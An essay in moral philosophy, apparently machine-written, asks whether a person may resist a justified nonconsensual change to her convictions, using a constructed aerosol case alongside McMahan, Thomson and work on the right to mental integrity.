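# Resisting Justified Interference with One's Mind

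## What does it mean to resist a justified interference with one's mind?

The ethics of self-defence asks when, and how far, one person may harm another to protect herself. In most of the cases it considers, someone attacks without any right to, and the victim may fight back within limits. A smaller and more contested part of the literature deals with threats from people who are acting as they should, such as a rescuer who can save a crowd only by harming a bystander. Philosophers disagree about whether the bystander, who has also done nothing wrong, may fight the rescuer off.

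The same problem can arise when the harm falls on a mind. *Value modification* is a lasting change to what a person cares about or believes right, made by someone else without her consent. The person whose values would change is the *target*, and the person or body making the change is the *interferer*. Suppose the change is justified because it will prevent a much greater evil or because a legitimate authority has ordered it. May the target still resist, and by what means? A rule that she may never resist would require her to let someone else change her conscience, while a rule that she may always resist would let her prevent something that there was good moral reason to do.

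Nearly all the philosophical work on resisting justified threats is about killing. Death and a changed conscience are different losses, so extending a conclusion about one to the other requires a separate argument.

### The aerosol case

It helps to have one case to keep coming back to. This one is a construction, and nothing like it has happened.

A doctor has 100 patients with a fatal infection. He can save them only by releasing an aerosol into the building's ventilation shaft. The shaft also opens into the flat of a neighbour, Ines, and carries air to the wards only while her vent is open. The aerosol only benefits the patients, but it will permanently replace Ines's central moral and religious commitments. Her memory and intelligence will not change, so she will remember her old beliefs but no longer hold them. The doctor does not want this side effect, which adds nothing to the cure.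 Ines did not cause the infection, has no special tie to the patients and has agreed to nothing. Both of them know all this.

She has five options:

1. She can refuse to cooperate. She gives neither consent nor help, and the doctor must manage without her.
2. She can wear a mask. The aerosol does not reach her, and the patients still get it.
3. She can shut the vent. This does the doctor no injury, but the rescue stops and the patients die.
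4. She can tell the doctor a lie that makes him call off the release, with the same result for the patients.
5. She can injure the doctor to keep him from releasing the aerosol.

The mask protects Ines without making anyone else worse off. Shutting the vent *thwarts* the rescue, meaning that the good it would have done is lost. The lie also thwarts it, by distorting the doctor's own judgement, and an injury does him bodily harm. There is no reason to expect a single verdict on "resistance" to cover all of these acts.

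The structure of Ines's case comes from a wartime example in the philosopher Jeff McMahan's *Self-Defense Against Justified Threateners* (2014), in which bombers can save 100 civilians only by a raid that will also kill five innocent villagers. Ines is in the villagers' position, except that she will survive.

### Rights that bind others and rights that merely permit

Ines presumably has a right that the doctor leave her convictions alone. She may also have a right to resist him. These would be different kinds of rights, which the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) distinguished. According to the definitions in *Rights* (2005), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, A has a *claim* that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. A has a *privilege*, also called a *liberty*, to do something if and only if A has no duty not to do it. An employee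 has a claim to her wages, because her employer owes them to her. Someone who finds a shell on the beach has only a liberty to pick it up. Other people on the beach have the same liberty, so whoever picks it up first does not wrong the others.

Ines's right over her own mind, whatever its exact content and weight, is a claim-right, which means that it puts the doctor under a duty. A permission to resist would be a liberty, which does not by itself oblige anyone else to let her exercise it. If Ines may shut the vent, it does not follow that the doctor must leave it shut. In Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, an extreme example, everyone has an unlimited liberty to defend himself but no claim against being attacked.

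Whether someone may resist is a separate question from whether others may stop her, since it can also be wrong for her to resist and wrong for others to prevent it. Jeremy Waldron gives the example of antiwar protesters who hold a rowdy demonstration near a Remembrance Day service. Perhaps they act wrongly. On one reading of the example, stopping them by force would still wrong them, because they have a claim against interference with a choice they ought not to make. Similarly, Ines could be wrong to shut the vent and yet have a claim that nobody drag her away from it.

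It is sometimes permissible to act against another person's claim-right. McMahan calls an act that goes against a right an *infringement* if it is permissible all things considered, and a *violation* if it is wrong. (Judith Jarvis Thomson uses "infringement" for every act that goes against a right, and "violation" only for the wrongful ones.) In the standard example, a starving man eats a pie that somebody has left to cool on a window sill. He may be entirely permitted to eat it, but afterwards he should apologise, and pay for the pie if he can. These duties are evidence that the owner still had a right to the pie while the man was eating it.

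Some philosophers reject this picture. *Specificationists* hold that every right comes with its exceptions built in. On their view, Ines has a right against having her convictions replaced unless, say, 100 lives depend on it, so the doctor infringes nothing. Ines would then have no right left to defend, and much of the puzzle would go away, though this is an inference from the view and not something its defenders have argued about minds. Joel Feinberg and Thomson object that nobody could write out all the exceptions to even the simplest right. They add that a right defined this way can only be the conclusion of a moral argument, never a premise. Thomson also thinks that specificationists cannot explain the apology and the payment for the pie. These objections have drawn replies, and the dispute continues. But the usual account of harming innocent people for a greater good takes Thomson's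 side, and the puzzle about resistance gets most of its force from that account.

McMahan also distinguishes three terms that are often confused in everyday speech. An act is *permissible* if it is not wrong, all things considered. It is *justified* if it is permissible and there is also a positive moral reason to do it. It is *required* if the moral reasons for it are decisive, so that not doing it would be wrong. Humming in the bath is permissible but not justified in this sense. The doctor's release of the aerosol is justified by stipulation, but the case leaves open whether it is also required. Ines can resist permissibly without having the better moral reasons, as long as her resistance is not wrong.

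### Just and justified threateners

Two cases in Helen Frowe and Jonathan Parry's *Self-Defense* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) raise the question of how it can ever be permissible to harm someone who has a right against harm. In the first, a man tries to kill another out of jealousy, and the victim can survive only by throwing a grenade at him. In the second, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and an engineer can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one workman.

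The jealous attacker is *liable* to be killed, meaning that in the circumstances he has no right not to be killed. On the most common account, he forfeited that right by attacking. He may not fight back against the grenade, and if it kills him, he has no complaint and nobody owes his estate compensation. Liability is not the same as deserving to suffer, and some writers apply the term even where no right has been forfeited. Victor Tadros points out that a person can be liable to pay tax without having done anything to lose her right to her income.

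The workman on the side track is different because he has done nothing to lose his right, and Ines is in the same position. The engineer has a *lesser-evil justification* for overriding the workman's right. In *Proportionate Defense* (2014), McMahan warns against taking that label literally. The harm prevented must be *substantially* greater than the harm inflicted, not just slightly greater, because the person who suffers it still has a right against it.

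McMahan distinguishes two kinds of people who are morally justified in threatening harm. A *just threatener* threatens only harm that the victim is liable to or deserves. A *justified threatener* will infringe the rights of someone who still has them. The corresponding terms for interference with minds are *just interferer* and *justified interferer*.

The victim of a just threatener normally has no right of defence. If he has no right that others not do something to him, he can hardly have a right to harm them to prevent it. McMahan allows an odd exception. An agent of a terrorist group has found out where his comrades have hidden a large bomb, and he has resolved to disarm it during the night. But he is now about to commit a murder, and a police sniper is about to shoot him. He is liable to be shot, since he has forfeited his right against it. Yet if hundreds of people will die unless he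 lives until nightfall, the need to save them gives him a lesser-evil justification for killing the sniper.

The argument from forfeiture does not apply to a justified threatener. Ines has not lost her claim against the doctor, so if he goes ahead he will wrong her, though permissibly. This is therefore the only sort of threatener against whom the target still has a right of her own to defend. Whether she may defend it, and how forcefully, is a separate question, because a claim that survives being overridden need not come with a liberty to enforce it.

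Someone might be liable to have his values changed. If the neighbour had infected the patients on purpose, and would keep infecting people for as long as he hated them, a doctor who removed the hatred might be a just interferer, and the neighbour would then have no more standing to resist than the jealous attacker has. McMahan's discussion is about bodily harm and does not settle this, but one of his remarks suggests caution. Liability is always to a particular amount of harm. Many people have been liable to be killed, but McMahan holds that nobody has ever been liable to years of continuous torture. If bad conduct cannot make a person liable to that, it is at least an open question whether it can make him liable to have his conscience replaced.

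### Proportionality, narrow and wide

Defence must also be *proportionate*, which means roughly that its bad effects must not be excessive in relation to the good it does. This involves two separate tests, one for harm to people who are liable to it and one for harm to people who are not. In Frowe and Parry's example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andy attacks Victor, who can save himself with a grenade that will hurt both Andy and a bystander, Billy. Their injuries can't simply be added together and compared with what Victor stands to lose, because Andy is liable to some harm and Billy to none.

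*Narrow* proportionality governs what Victor does to Andy. A harm fails this test if it exceeds the maximum harm to which the person is liable. In McMahan's illustration, a man who is culpably torturing someone can be liable to be killed if nothing else will stop him, even though death is worse than the torture. But someone who can avoid a vicious pinch only by killing the pincher has to put up with the pinch.

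*Wide* proportionality applies to what happens to Billy. A harm to a person who is not liable fails this test if it exceeds what a lesser-evil justification can support. Here, by contrast, the good has to be much larger than the harm. Both tests can apply to the harm done to one person. Suppose a man is partly responsible for a threat and so liable to harm up to an amount *x*, but stopping the threat requires harming him by *x + n*. The extra *n* is disproportionate in the narrow sense, but it may still be permissible if the threat is grave enough to justify *n* as the lesser evil. A harm that fails the wide test cannot be justified in this way, and McMahan takes that failure to be enough to make an act impermissible.

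In the aerosol case, the doctor harms someone who is not liable, so he must pass the wide test. By assumption, saving 100 lives is enough to pass it. If Ines breaks the doctor's arm, the test she faces depends on whether he is liable to defensive harm even though his interference is justified. If he is liable, the narrow test applies and she has some leeway. If he is not, she must pass the wide test or find another kind of justification.

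*Necessity* is a separate requirement that people often confuse with proportionality. On McMahan's account, necessity compares a defensive act with other ways of averting the same harm, whereas proportionality compares it with doing nothing. If an act fails only the necessity requirement, the defender can still protect herself some other way, but if the only act that would protect her is disproportionate, she has to submit. If Ines could protect herself with a mask on the shelf, breaking the doctor's arm would be unnecessary. The harsher options are therefore worth discussing only if we assume that the milder ones are unavailable.

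### Two routes to a justification

So far the doctor's justification has rested on what the aerosol will achieve, but it could instead rest on authority. Suppose that the doctor is carrying out a legitimate public health body's order to release the aerosol. How that affects Ines's position depends on what legitimate authority is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes three conceptions. On the weakest, an authority is merely justified in issuing and enforcing directives, whether or not anybody has a duty to obey or not to interfere. An order of that kind would barely change Ines's position. On a stronger conception, the authority has a *normative power*, an ability to create duties by following a procedure, much as a person creates a duty for herself by promising. A valid order would then give Ines a duty to obey it and a further duty not to interfere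 with its enforcement. The strongest conception adds a claim-right to rule, so that her duties correspond to a right that the authority holds.

Christopher Morris and William Edmundson defend a variation that keeps the duty not to interfere but drops the duty to obey. One can infer that, in the aerosol case, Ines could permissibly refuse to cooperate but could not shut the vent. Most people probably think that subjects of a legitimate authority have an obligation to obey it, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* notes that some philosophers think this obligation arises only if further conditions are met.

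The two routes depend on different facts. A lesser-evil justification depends on the numbers, so the doctor's case may fail if there are two patients instead of 100. Most theorists of authority think a valid directive binds because of who issued it and in what form, regardless of what it requires. On that view, an order could bind Ines even where the numbers alone would not justify the doctor. She might be free to shut the vent if the doctor is acting on his own judgement, but have a duty to leave it open if he has a valid order. Or the order might change nothing, if the authority has only a liberty to enforce its will or if a person's convictions lie outside its powers.

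## What right does a person have over her own values, and how weighty is it?

Ines has something to defend only if the doctor owes it to her to leave her convictions alone. Her claim against him would most naturally be called the *right to mental integrity*, a right against certain kinds of nonconsensual interference with one's mind. Lawyers and philosophers have proposed it as a counterpart to the right to bodily integrity. The bodily right explains why an intruder wrongs a sleeping person by injecting her, even with harmless salt water.

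Some legal texts already contain the right. Article 3 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right to respect for his or her physical and mental integrity. But Ligthart (2025) points out in *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* that case law is scarce, and nobody has settled how far the right extends or what can outweigh it. Even a settled legal right would not be enough for Ines, who needs a moral right because the law may be morally mistaken. Several philosophers defend one, and Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2024) find in *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* that their definitions differ but mostly include protection against at least some mental interference without consent.

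### The case for the right

Much of the recent discussion goes back to a 2014 article by two legal scholars, Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel. They find it strange that cutting another person's hair can be a crime when deliberately causing mental suffering often isn't. They also imagine tools that could change people's desires and beliefs without pain, bodily injury or long indoctrination. They argue that governments obviously should not be free to use such tools, so people must have a right that protects them from this.

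Douglas and Forsberg (2021), in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, think this argument draws its conclusion too quickly. Perhaps states should keep out of people's minds only because interfering would usually do more harm than good, a reason that doesn't depend on rights. But in the aerosol case the interference does much more good than harm, so if harm on balance were the only objection to altering people's minds, Ines would have no complaint.

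Douglas and Forsberg look for better support in our intuitions about pairs of cases. In one pair, a barista thinks a regular customer looks a little down and secretly slips a mild, short-acting antidepressant into his coffee. Another barista thinks her customer looks wheezy and secretly slips in a mild asthma drug. The bodily interference is about the same, but giving the antidepressant seems more seriously wrong, or wrong in a different way. A separate duty not to interfere with other people's minds would explain the difference. It would also explain what is wrong with hypnotising someone against her will, which hardly interferes with her body.

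The same comparison applies to Ines. Suppose the aerosol passed through her lungs and had no further effect. The doctor should still have asked her, but few people would think she had much reason to fight it. Nearly everything she stands to lose depends on what the aerosol does to her convictions.

Another argument appeals to consistency. People who believe in a right to bodily integrity usually justify it by saying that we own ourselves, that each person is sovereign over herself, or that control over one's body protects one's autonomy. All three reasons seem to apply to the mind too. Douglas and Forsberg suggest that self-ownership and sovereignty may even support a right over the mind more strongly, because most leading accounts of the self give the mind a larger part in it than the body. The argument won't persuade anyone who rejects the right to bodily integrity, but few people do.

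The third rationale is technological, and it mostly addresses doubts about whether the law needs a new right. Lawyers once assumed that nobody could reach into another person's mind. Drugs and electrodes now make this possible, but one could argue that the right to bodily integrity already covers them. Douglas and Forsberg reply with the example of a housemate who sneaks into your room and relieves the pain in your leg with magnets held just above your scalp. She seems to wrong you even though she never touches you. This rationale adds little to the moral question about Ines, since her case assumes that the technology exists.

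Douglas and Forsberg think each rationale for the right has some plausibility, but they do not commit themselves to the right. They leave open whether there is a decisive reason against recognizing it in law, such as the cost of enforcing it.

### Is the right superfluous or too demanding?

The bioethicists Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel (2024) raise two main objections in *Neurorights in question*. The first is that some definitions of the right are so broad that people would violate it all the time, which would trivialise the harms it is supposed to address. The second is that the right is superfluous, because we already have the ideas of autonomy, manipulation, privacy, bodily rights and harm. They also think that talk of a right puts too much weight on consent.

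If they are correct that the right is superfluous, Ines would still have a complaint based on an older right. Most of the older rights fit her case badly. The doctor does not manipulate her, since he tells her everything and is not trying to steer her. He learns nothing about her private thoughts, and he barely affects her body. Autonomy fits much better, because someone else is deciding which values she will live by. Readers who dislike the term "mental integrity" can therefore take the rest of the discussion to be about a claim based on autonomy, and the puzzle about resistance would be the same.

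*In defence of mental integrity*, Aas's reply in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, compares the right to mental integrity with rights to the integrity of a body, a territory or a body of data. Aas argues that in each case we protect a boundary to keep an underlying system integrated. He argues that the right isn't superfluous, because the boundary around the mind differs from the boundaries that define our rights over our bodies, selves and lives. Crossing it without consent need not always count as a trespass, which makes the right less demanding. Aas admits that the right faces many difficulties, and concludes only that we may well need it.

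His account may have trouble explaining why Ines is a victim. Her new commitments might be as coherent as her old ones, in which case her mind would be as integrated after the release as before. To count her as a victim, one would have to say that the system includes the particular convictions she has now, not just their coherence.

Ligthart answers the worry about demandingness differently. A right can be broad in scope without forbidding everything within that scope. Germany's constitutional right to the free development of one's personality covers feeding pigeons in the park and riding in the woods, but the state may still restrict both for good reasons. People also consent to many everyday influences, at least implicitly, when they open a newspaper or go on listening to an argument. Ligthart adds that human rights mainly bind states. That legal point does not apply to a moral right against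 one's neighbours, but the distinction between what a right covers and what it finally forbids does.

### Which influences count as interference?

The doctor might change Ines as deeply by arguing her out of her religion as he would by using the aerosol. But Douglas and Forsberg doubt that a persuasive argument infringes anyone's mental integrity, even without consent. The usual explanation is that she can think over, question and reject an argument, but can't do this with a chemical.

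Bublitz and Merkel distinguish *indirect* influences, which a person perceives through the senses, from *direct* ones, such as drugs and brain stimulation, which reach the brain by another route. This distinction does not quite match the explanation. A subliminal image enters through the eyes but gives the viewer no chance to assess it, while a brain-to-brain link could deliver a message without using the senses and still leave the receiver free to decide whether to believe it. Cassinadri (2025), in *The Right to Mental Integrity*, therefore asks whether an influence *bypasses* the person's reasoning, whatever route it takes.

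Most drugs and brain stimulation bypass reasoning, and so does some manipulation. Ordinary nudges are harder to classify. Cafeteria staff who put the salad at eye level are trying to influence what people choose, and Douglas and Forsberg think even this might infringe the right. Adding a threshold of significance helps here. In Cassinadri's example, wearing a perfume that stirs a slight feeling in passers-by is harmless self-expression, but a chemist who made one that caused everybody to fall in love with him would have gone too far. Nobody has located the threshold precisely. The aerosol is well above it on any reasonable view, since it bypasses Ines's reasoning completely and changes what matters most to her.

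Cassinadri adds the condition that the influence must cause mental harm. He distinguishes suffering and distress from the loss of a mental function, and he treats damage to someone's personality or identity, including a forced change of values, as a special and serious kind of either. It isn't obvious that Ines meets this condition. She may feel no distress afterwards, and she can still think, plan and remember. It is also unclear whether she has lost the ability to live by her own commitments, since she will have new ones that she can live by. Ligthart gives a reason to drop the condition. Secretly using small electric currents to make someone happier or more empathetic looks like a paradigm case of interference, and it might not harm her at all. He would count any significant interference as an infringement, and say that harm makes an infringement harder to justify.

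Some definitions also make the right depend on intention. David Birks and Alena Buyx, like Elizabeth Shaw, define the wrong as *intentionally* altering someone's mental states by means other than reasoning with her. The doctor foresees the change in Ines but doesn't intend it, so on these definitions he might not infringe her right to mental integrity. Ligthart objects that such a condition would leave people unprotected against serious side effects of compulsory treatment, such as depression, just because nobody intended them. Thomson's article *Self-Defense* (1991) gives a more general reason to doubt the condition. Alfred wants his dying wife dead and buys what he believes is poison, but it is the only cure for her illness. Surely he may give it to her, despite what he intends. Thomson concludes that intentions make no difference to whether an act is permissible, although they do affect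 how we should judge the agent. This thesis is controversial, and it concerns permissibility rather than the scope of rights. Still, it would be odd if Ines's claim over her own conscience depended on what the doctor intended when he opened the valve.

### Absolute, specified and overridable rights

So far it seems that Ines has a right over her own values and that this right covers the aerosol. Whether the right still holds when 100 lives are at stake depends on its structure.

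The right might be *absolute*, so that nothing could justify infringing it. Human rights law treats some rights this way, including freedom of thought and the right not to be tortured. If Ines's right is like these, the doctor may not release the aerosol, whether to save 100 patients or 100,000. If he did, he would be a well-meaning but unjust attacker, and the ordinary rules of self-defence would apply to him. The puzzle would disappear, because no interference with her values could be justified. Many people will find this hard to accept when the number of patients gets large enough.

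An absolutist can soften the view by protecting only a core of the mind. Cassinadri takes this approach and connects the core with human dignity. He tentatively suggests that the part nobody can give up is the set of capacities a person uses to control her own mental states. But Ines keeps her intelligence, and the day after the aerosol is released she can weigh reasons as well as she could the day before. An absolute right to these capacities might therefore not cover her convictions. Someone could reply that controlling one's mind includes having a say in one's convictions, and that the aerosol takes this say away from her once, on the matters where it counts most. Cassinadri leaves open which parts of the mind society may sometimes override.

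If her right is instead *specified*, with an exception for cases like this one, Ines has no right at stake that she could defend by force. She might still be free to put on a mask, since she hardly needs a right against the doctor to do something that makes nobody worse off.

Thomson's argument leaves open whether specification is right about the aerosol case. She says that everyone has a right not to be killed "other things being equal", which she admits is vague. This seems to support specification, but she distinguishes between a person who lacks the right because other things are not equal and a person whose right is overridden. She sets the second possibility aside only because her main cases weigh one life against one other, and there she sees no better reason to think that a bystander's right is overridden than that he lacks it. That reason does not cover the aerosol case, which has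 100 lives on one side.

To help test the specified view, suppose that a month after the release someone discovers an antidote that would restore Ines's old convictions, and that the doctor has the only dose. Most people would probably say he owes it to her, just as the starving man has a duty to pay for the pie. But if he never infringed a right of hers, as the specified view holds, giving her the antidote would only be a kindness.

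The doctor's debt makes sense if the right is *overridable*, meaning that strong enough reasons can justify infringing it but do not cancel it. Most human rights work this way. A court-ordered blood test for DNA evidence, for example, infringes the suspect's right to private life but can be justified. Ligthart adds that graver infringements need stronger reasons, so surgery without consent is harder to justify than a blood test, and he expects the same to hold for the mind. Even Lavazza (2018), who calls the right to mental integrity fundamental in *Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity*, accepts that it may not be absolute when something equally important, like physical safety, is at high risk. He would then still use the right to limit how far the interference goes.

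Ines's right therefore still constrains the doctor even though he may override it. If he can save the patients with a milder drug, he must use that instead, and if he has a spare mask, he should give it to her. If he has no alternative and goes ahead, he infringes a claim that she still has. The puzzle about resistance arises in full only on this view. The legal analogy does not prove the view, because lawmakers design rights for courts to balance and morality may work differently. But the view explains the antidote case better than specification does, and it does not require the doctor to let patients die however many there are.

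### How grave is the loss?

The weight of the right also limits what Ines could do to defend it. In one of Thomson's cases, a driver is chasing you around a meadow in a truck, and you can stop him only by blowing it up with an antitank gun. She thinks that you may kill him to save your life, your eyes or your legs, even if somebody has drugged him and he is not at fault, but that you may not kill him to keep your wallet or your hat, even if he is a villain. She is less sure about cases in between. If he would take only your left foot, it might matter whether he is at fault.

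Thomson explains the limit by the *stringency* of the right at stake. A more stringent right can support more forceful defence. She counts both the right not to be killed and the right that a rapist violates as very stringent. Rape is grave whether or not it causes lasting physical injury, so a right can be very stringent even when the body heals completely. A right over one's values could therefore be stringent too, but Thomson does not discuss such a right, so its place on her scale has to be inferred.

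Cassinadri grades mental harms by their severity, duration and reversibility, and by how central the affected part of the mind is. An aerosol that changed Ines's convictions for an afternoon would be much less serious than one that changed them for good. But even a temporary change could have permanent results if she left her religious order or broke off a marriage that afternoon. A permanent change might be one that doesn't wear off but that she could still reason her way out of, returning to her old faith, or one that makes her unable to give up the new commitments whatever she learns. The second is worse because it also damages her ability to correct herself.

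How central a value is to a person matters at least as much. If the aerosol made Ines support a different football team, she would have a complaint, but nobody would think she could break someone's arm to prevent it. Her moral and religious commitments are different because so much else in her life depends on them, including her friendships, how she spends her money and what she would refuse to do under pressure.

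However, Ines keeps her memory and intelligence, and she will still recognise her family and enjoy her meals, which suggests that the loss is less serious. On most views she survives, so equating the change with death would be an exaggeration. One could even argue that it is less bad than blindness, because a blind person has to cope with her loss every day, whereas Ines may get on perfectly well with her new convictions. But this argument relies on the standpoint of someone whom the aerosol has already changed. A drug that left people too dull to miss their intelligence would still harm them.

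Ines might prefer death to losing her faith, as many martyrs have. Her preference is relevant because it shows how central her faith is to her. But it can't settle the limit by itself, since a man who values his hat more than his life still may not kill to keep it.

Perhaps the best way to judge how serious the loss is would be to replace the doctor with a fanatic who has no patients to save and wants to use the same aerosol on Ines because he hates her religion. She can stop him only by killing him, and it seems plausible that she is permitted to. If so, permanently losing one's central convictions is roughly as serious as losing one's eyes or legs. Lesser changes are less serious, and a change in which football team she supports is about as serious as losing the hat. People who think she must submit to the fanatic will rank the loss of her convictions closer to the loss of the left foot.

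This ranking sets only an upper limit on what Ines may do to the doctor. Thomson's drivers have no right to do what they are doing, but the doctor is acting permissibly, so it does not follow that Ines may do to him whatever she may do to the fanatic.

### Does later approval lessen the wrong?

After the release, Ines might be glad of what happened. She might thank the doctor and say that her old religion made her narrow and afraid. Zohny and colleagues, whose view Cassinadri discusses, hold that the relevant harm is *alienation* from one's own mental states. If Ines feels entirely at home with her new convictions, she does not seem alienated from them, and so the aerosol would not have harmed her in the relevant way.

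Two epilepsy patients show why alienation seems important. Both received the same kind of brain implant, which warned them of coming seizures. Rita Leggett came to regard the device as part of herself and was badly distressed when it was later removed against her wishes. The other patient had never thought of herself as epileptic, and the warnings made her feel sick all the time and no longer in control. Cassinadri attributes the difference partly to how each woman already related to her illness. But both could judge the device by values of their own that predated it. If Ines approves of her new convictions, however, she may be judging them by standards that the aerosol gave her.

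Approval of that kind should count for little. Otherwise an interferer could reduce the wrong by being more thorough, and a drug that changed a person's convictions and made her grateful would be better than one that changed only her convictions. Ines's approval carries more weight if it rests on something the aerosol did not change. For example, she may have been trying for years to stop fearing hell, in which case the aerosol gave her what she already wanted. Cassinadri relies on a similar idea of authenticity, on which a change can strengthen the self if it is continuous with the person's developing core of values.

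Even well-founded approval reduces the harm more than it removes the wrong. The customer in the coffee shop may enjoy his good mood and still object, correctly, that the barista should have asked. Ines could forgive the doctor or turn down the antidote, and he would then owe her less. But she has to decide about the vent before the release, when she has not yet approved of anything. Predicted gratitude gives her a reason to give way only if it would come from values she already has.

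## If the interference is permissible, must resistance be impermissible?

The doctor may release the aerosol, and Ines may surely put on a mask, which makes nobody worse off. So a permissible interference does not make every kind of resistance impermissible. If she instead acts directly against the doctor, for instance by breaking his arm, it is more tempting to think that she must be acting wrongly, since he is doing nothing wrong.

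Ordinary cases of self-defence support the idea that permissible interference may not be resisted, since the jealous attacker may not fight back when his victim uses self-defence. Thomson's influential explanation of why he may not shows how widely this idea applies.

### Why an attacker may not fight back

Thomson starts by arguing that you are not justified in killing someone merely because he will otherwise kill you. The villainous driver in the truck will kill you unless you blow him up, and you may do so. But suppose he has an antitank gun of his own. Once you take aim, you will also kill him unless he shoots first, yet he plainly may not shoot.

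Thomson thinks the missing element is a fact about rights. Her argument uses four propositions, which come to this:

1. The driver has a right that you not kill him.
2. You have a right that he not kill you.
3. If he kills you, he will violate that right.
4. He will kill you unless you kill him.

She holds that the last three are true and together make the first false. The driver is about to violate your right, and only killing him will prevent it. He therefore has no right that you not kill him, and you may kill him.

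The driver might try the same argument in reverse, telling the court that he had a right to his life, that you were about to violate it, and that he had no other way of stopping you. Thomson calls this a "bad joke". The driver's version of the second proposition is false, because he ceased to have the right when he drove at you. A Hobbesian might answer that moral constraints no longer apply once a person's life is in danger, so even the villainous driver may shoot. Thomson doubts that anyone who says this can limit it to such cases. If danger to one's own life were enough, a prisoner starving in a dungeon would be permitted to eat a baby that his captors had put in with him.

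Thomson also applies the argument to people who are not at fault. In one case, a villain pushes a fat man off a cliff, and the man will crush you on your sun deck unless you shift the awning and deflect him onto the road below. Thomson thinks the man would violate your right by landing on you, even though he isn't doing anything, and so he may not fight back. Critics mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy object that a falling stone would then violate rights too. That dispute hardly affects the doctor, who knows what he is doing. But Thomson would also expect people who think the fat man keeps his right to think he may fight back, and she would count that in favour of her account. This matters for Ines because it means that, in Thomson's view, the ban on fighting back comes from having lost the right.

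According to Thomson, your permission to kill the driver, his lack of permission to fight back, and a stranger's permission to kill him on your behalf go "hand in hand" and have a common source. She allows that strangers should sometimes leave people to fight their own battles, but not when a life is at stake. She also denies that you have a special permission because the life in danger is your own. On her view, you may kill the driver because he will violate a right, and anybody may act on that fact. If all defence works this way, two people can never both be permitted to fight each other, and strangers may side only with the one who is permitted.

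### Where the argument stops

Suppose Ines tries to use Thomson's argument against the doctor. The second proposition fits her case, since she has a right that he leave her convictions alone. The third does not, because the doctor acts permissibly and so will only infringe her right.

Thomson's argument depends on this difference. In discussing the drugged driver, she asks whether morality might permit him to kill you even though you have a right that he not do so. She answers that he has at most an excuse, and only then concludes that he would violate your right. The doctor, by contrast, has a justification, so the argument doesn't show that he loses his right not to be injured, and Ines cannot use it to justify breaking his arm.

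The doctor can't use Thomson's theory of self-defence to show that Ines must submit. Under that theory, the villain is not allowed to fight back because he has lost his right, but Ines still has hers. McMahan observes that the theory doesn't explicitly cover people who threaten to infringe a right justifiably. Since Thomson seems to offer a complete account, he takes her silence to suggest that such people keep their rights. He also considers extending the theory so that people lose their rights by threatening infringements as well as violations. He finds this much too permissive, because strangers could then shoot down the bombers to save the villagers, even though the 100 civilians would die.

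Thomson comes closest to the aerosol case in her last section, on killings that save several people. If a trolley is heading for you, you may not turn it onto a bystander, and a stranger may not turn it for you. But she thinks a stranger may turn it away from five people and onto one, as the engineer does, because that saves a net four lives. She does not think saving more lives always justifies killing, since five starving people may not eat the neighbours' baby. She does not try to explain the difference here, but she insists that a good explanation must show why the numbers matter. She never asks whether the person on the side track may stop the stranger from turning the trolley. And she leaves aside the wartime pilot whose bombs will kill children near a munitions factory, because she finds it too hard to say how war affects self-defence.

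In a footnote, she tentatively mentions her earlier proposal that all six people on the tracks would have had a better chance of surviving if someone had decided in advance to turn the trolley whenever it threatened five. One could extend this to the aerosol. A resident who doesn't yet know which position she will be in is far more likely to be one of the 100 patients than the neighbour with the open vent. Ines might then seem to be resisting a policy that was in her own interest. However, she never agreed to the policy, and since she would sooner die than lose her faith, she might have rejected it even at those odds.

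Ines has kept her right, but it doesn't follow that she may fight. David Clark (2025), as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses people who culpably make themselves look dangerous, such as a prankster who points a realistic fake gun at someone and shouts a threat. Clark argues that the prankster keeps his right not to be harmed but forfeits much of what usually comes with it, including the right to fight back. Ines has done nothing like this, so the argument doesn't show that she must not resist. But if Clark is correct, having a right does not guarantee that one may use force to defend it.

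### Can each of two people be justified in stopping the other?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces a more general worry to Jeremy Waldron. It seems paradoxical that two people could each be justified in trying to bring about the other's death while keeping himself alive. Lang (2017), in *What Follows from Defensive Non-Liability?*, calls a related difficulty the "Symmetry Problem". A theory of self-defence should not give a culpable attacker the same permission as his victim, and Lang notes that theories on which the attacker loses his right avoid this. But this does not show that two people cannot have the same permission when neither is culpable.

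Whether there is a paradox depends on what "justified" means. Waldron's *Self-Defense: Agent-Neutral and Agent-Relative Accounts* (2000) asks whether a killing must be justified from a point of view other than the killer's, such as society's or God's, or whether a justification can be relative to the person who acts. An impartial judge who ranks outcomes would contradict themselves by saying both that it would be better if Anna survived and Ben died and that it would be better if Ben survived and Anna died. But two people whose plans conflict can consistently both have permission to act, because a permission does not rank outcomes.

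In football, a striker may try to score and the goalkeeper may try to stop her, because each has a liberty to try and neither has a claim to succeed. Likewise, the doctor's permission to release the aerosol does not include a claim against Ines. His position is weaker than the striker's, because he is acting against a duty he owes Ines. It would be odd if his permission to do so, by itself, put her under a duty to let him proceed.

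The idea that interference and resistance to it can both be permissible is not new. Ristroph (2009) points out in *Respect and Resistance in Punishment Theory* that Hobbes thought it coherent to speak of a right to resist even justified punishment.

However, the logic of liberties removes only one objection to resistance. Other people's claims can still make it impermissible. The goalkeeper may stop the shot, but she may not break the striker's leg, because the striker has a separate claim over her own body. The doctor has a claim over his body too, unless he has lost it. The patients might also have a claim that Ines leave the vent open. If so, she has a duty to leave it open because she owes it to the patients, not simply because the doctor is acting permissibly.

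### Two gladiators

Even if a combination involves no contradiction, there may be no real cases of it. McMahan says one kind of case is fairly easy to find. Suppose two night watchmen meet in a dark warehouse, each with excellent reason to think the other is a burglar about to shoot. Given his evidence, each is permitted to fire first. Philosophers call this *evidence-relative* permissibility. But anyone who knew the facts would tell both men to put down their guns. Ines and the doctor already know the facts, so this kind of mistake cannot explain how both might be permitted to use force.

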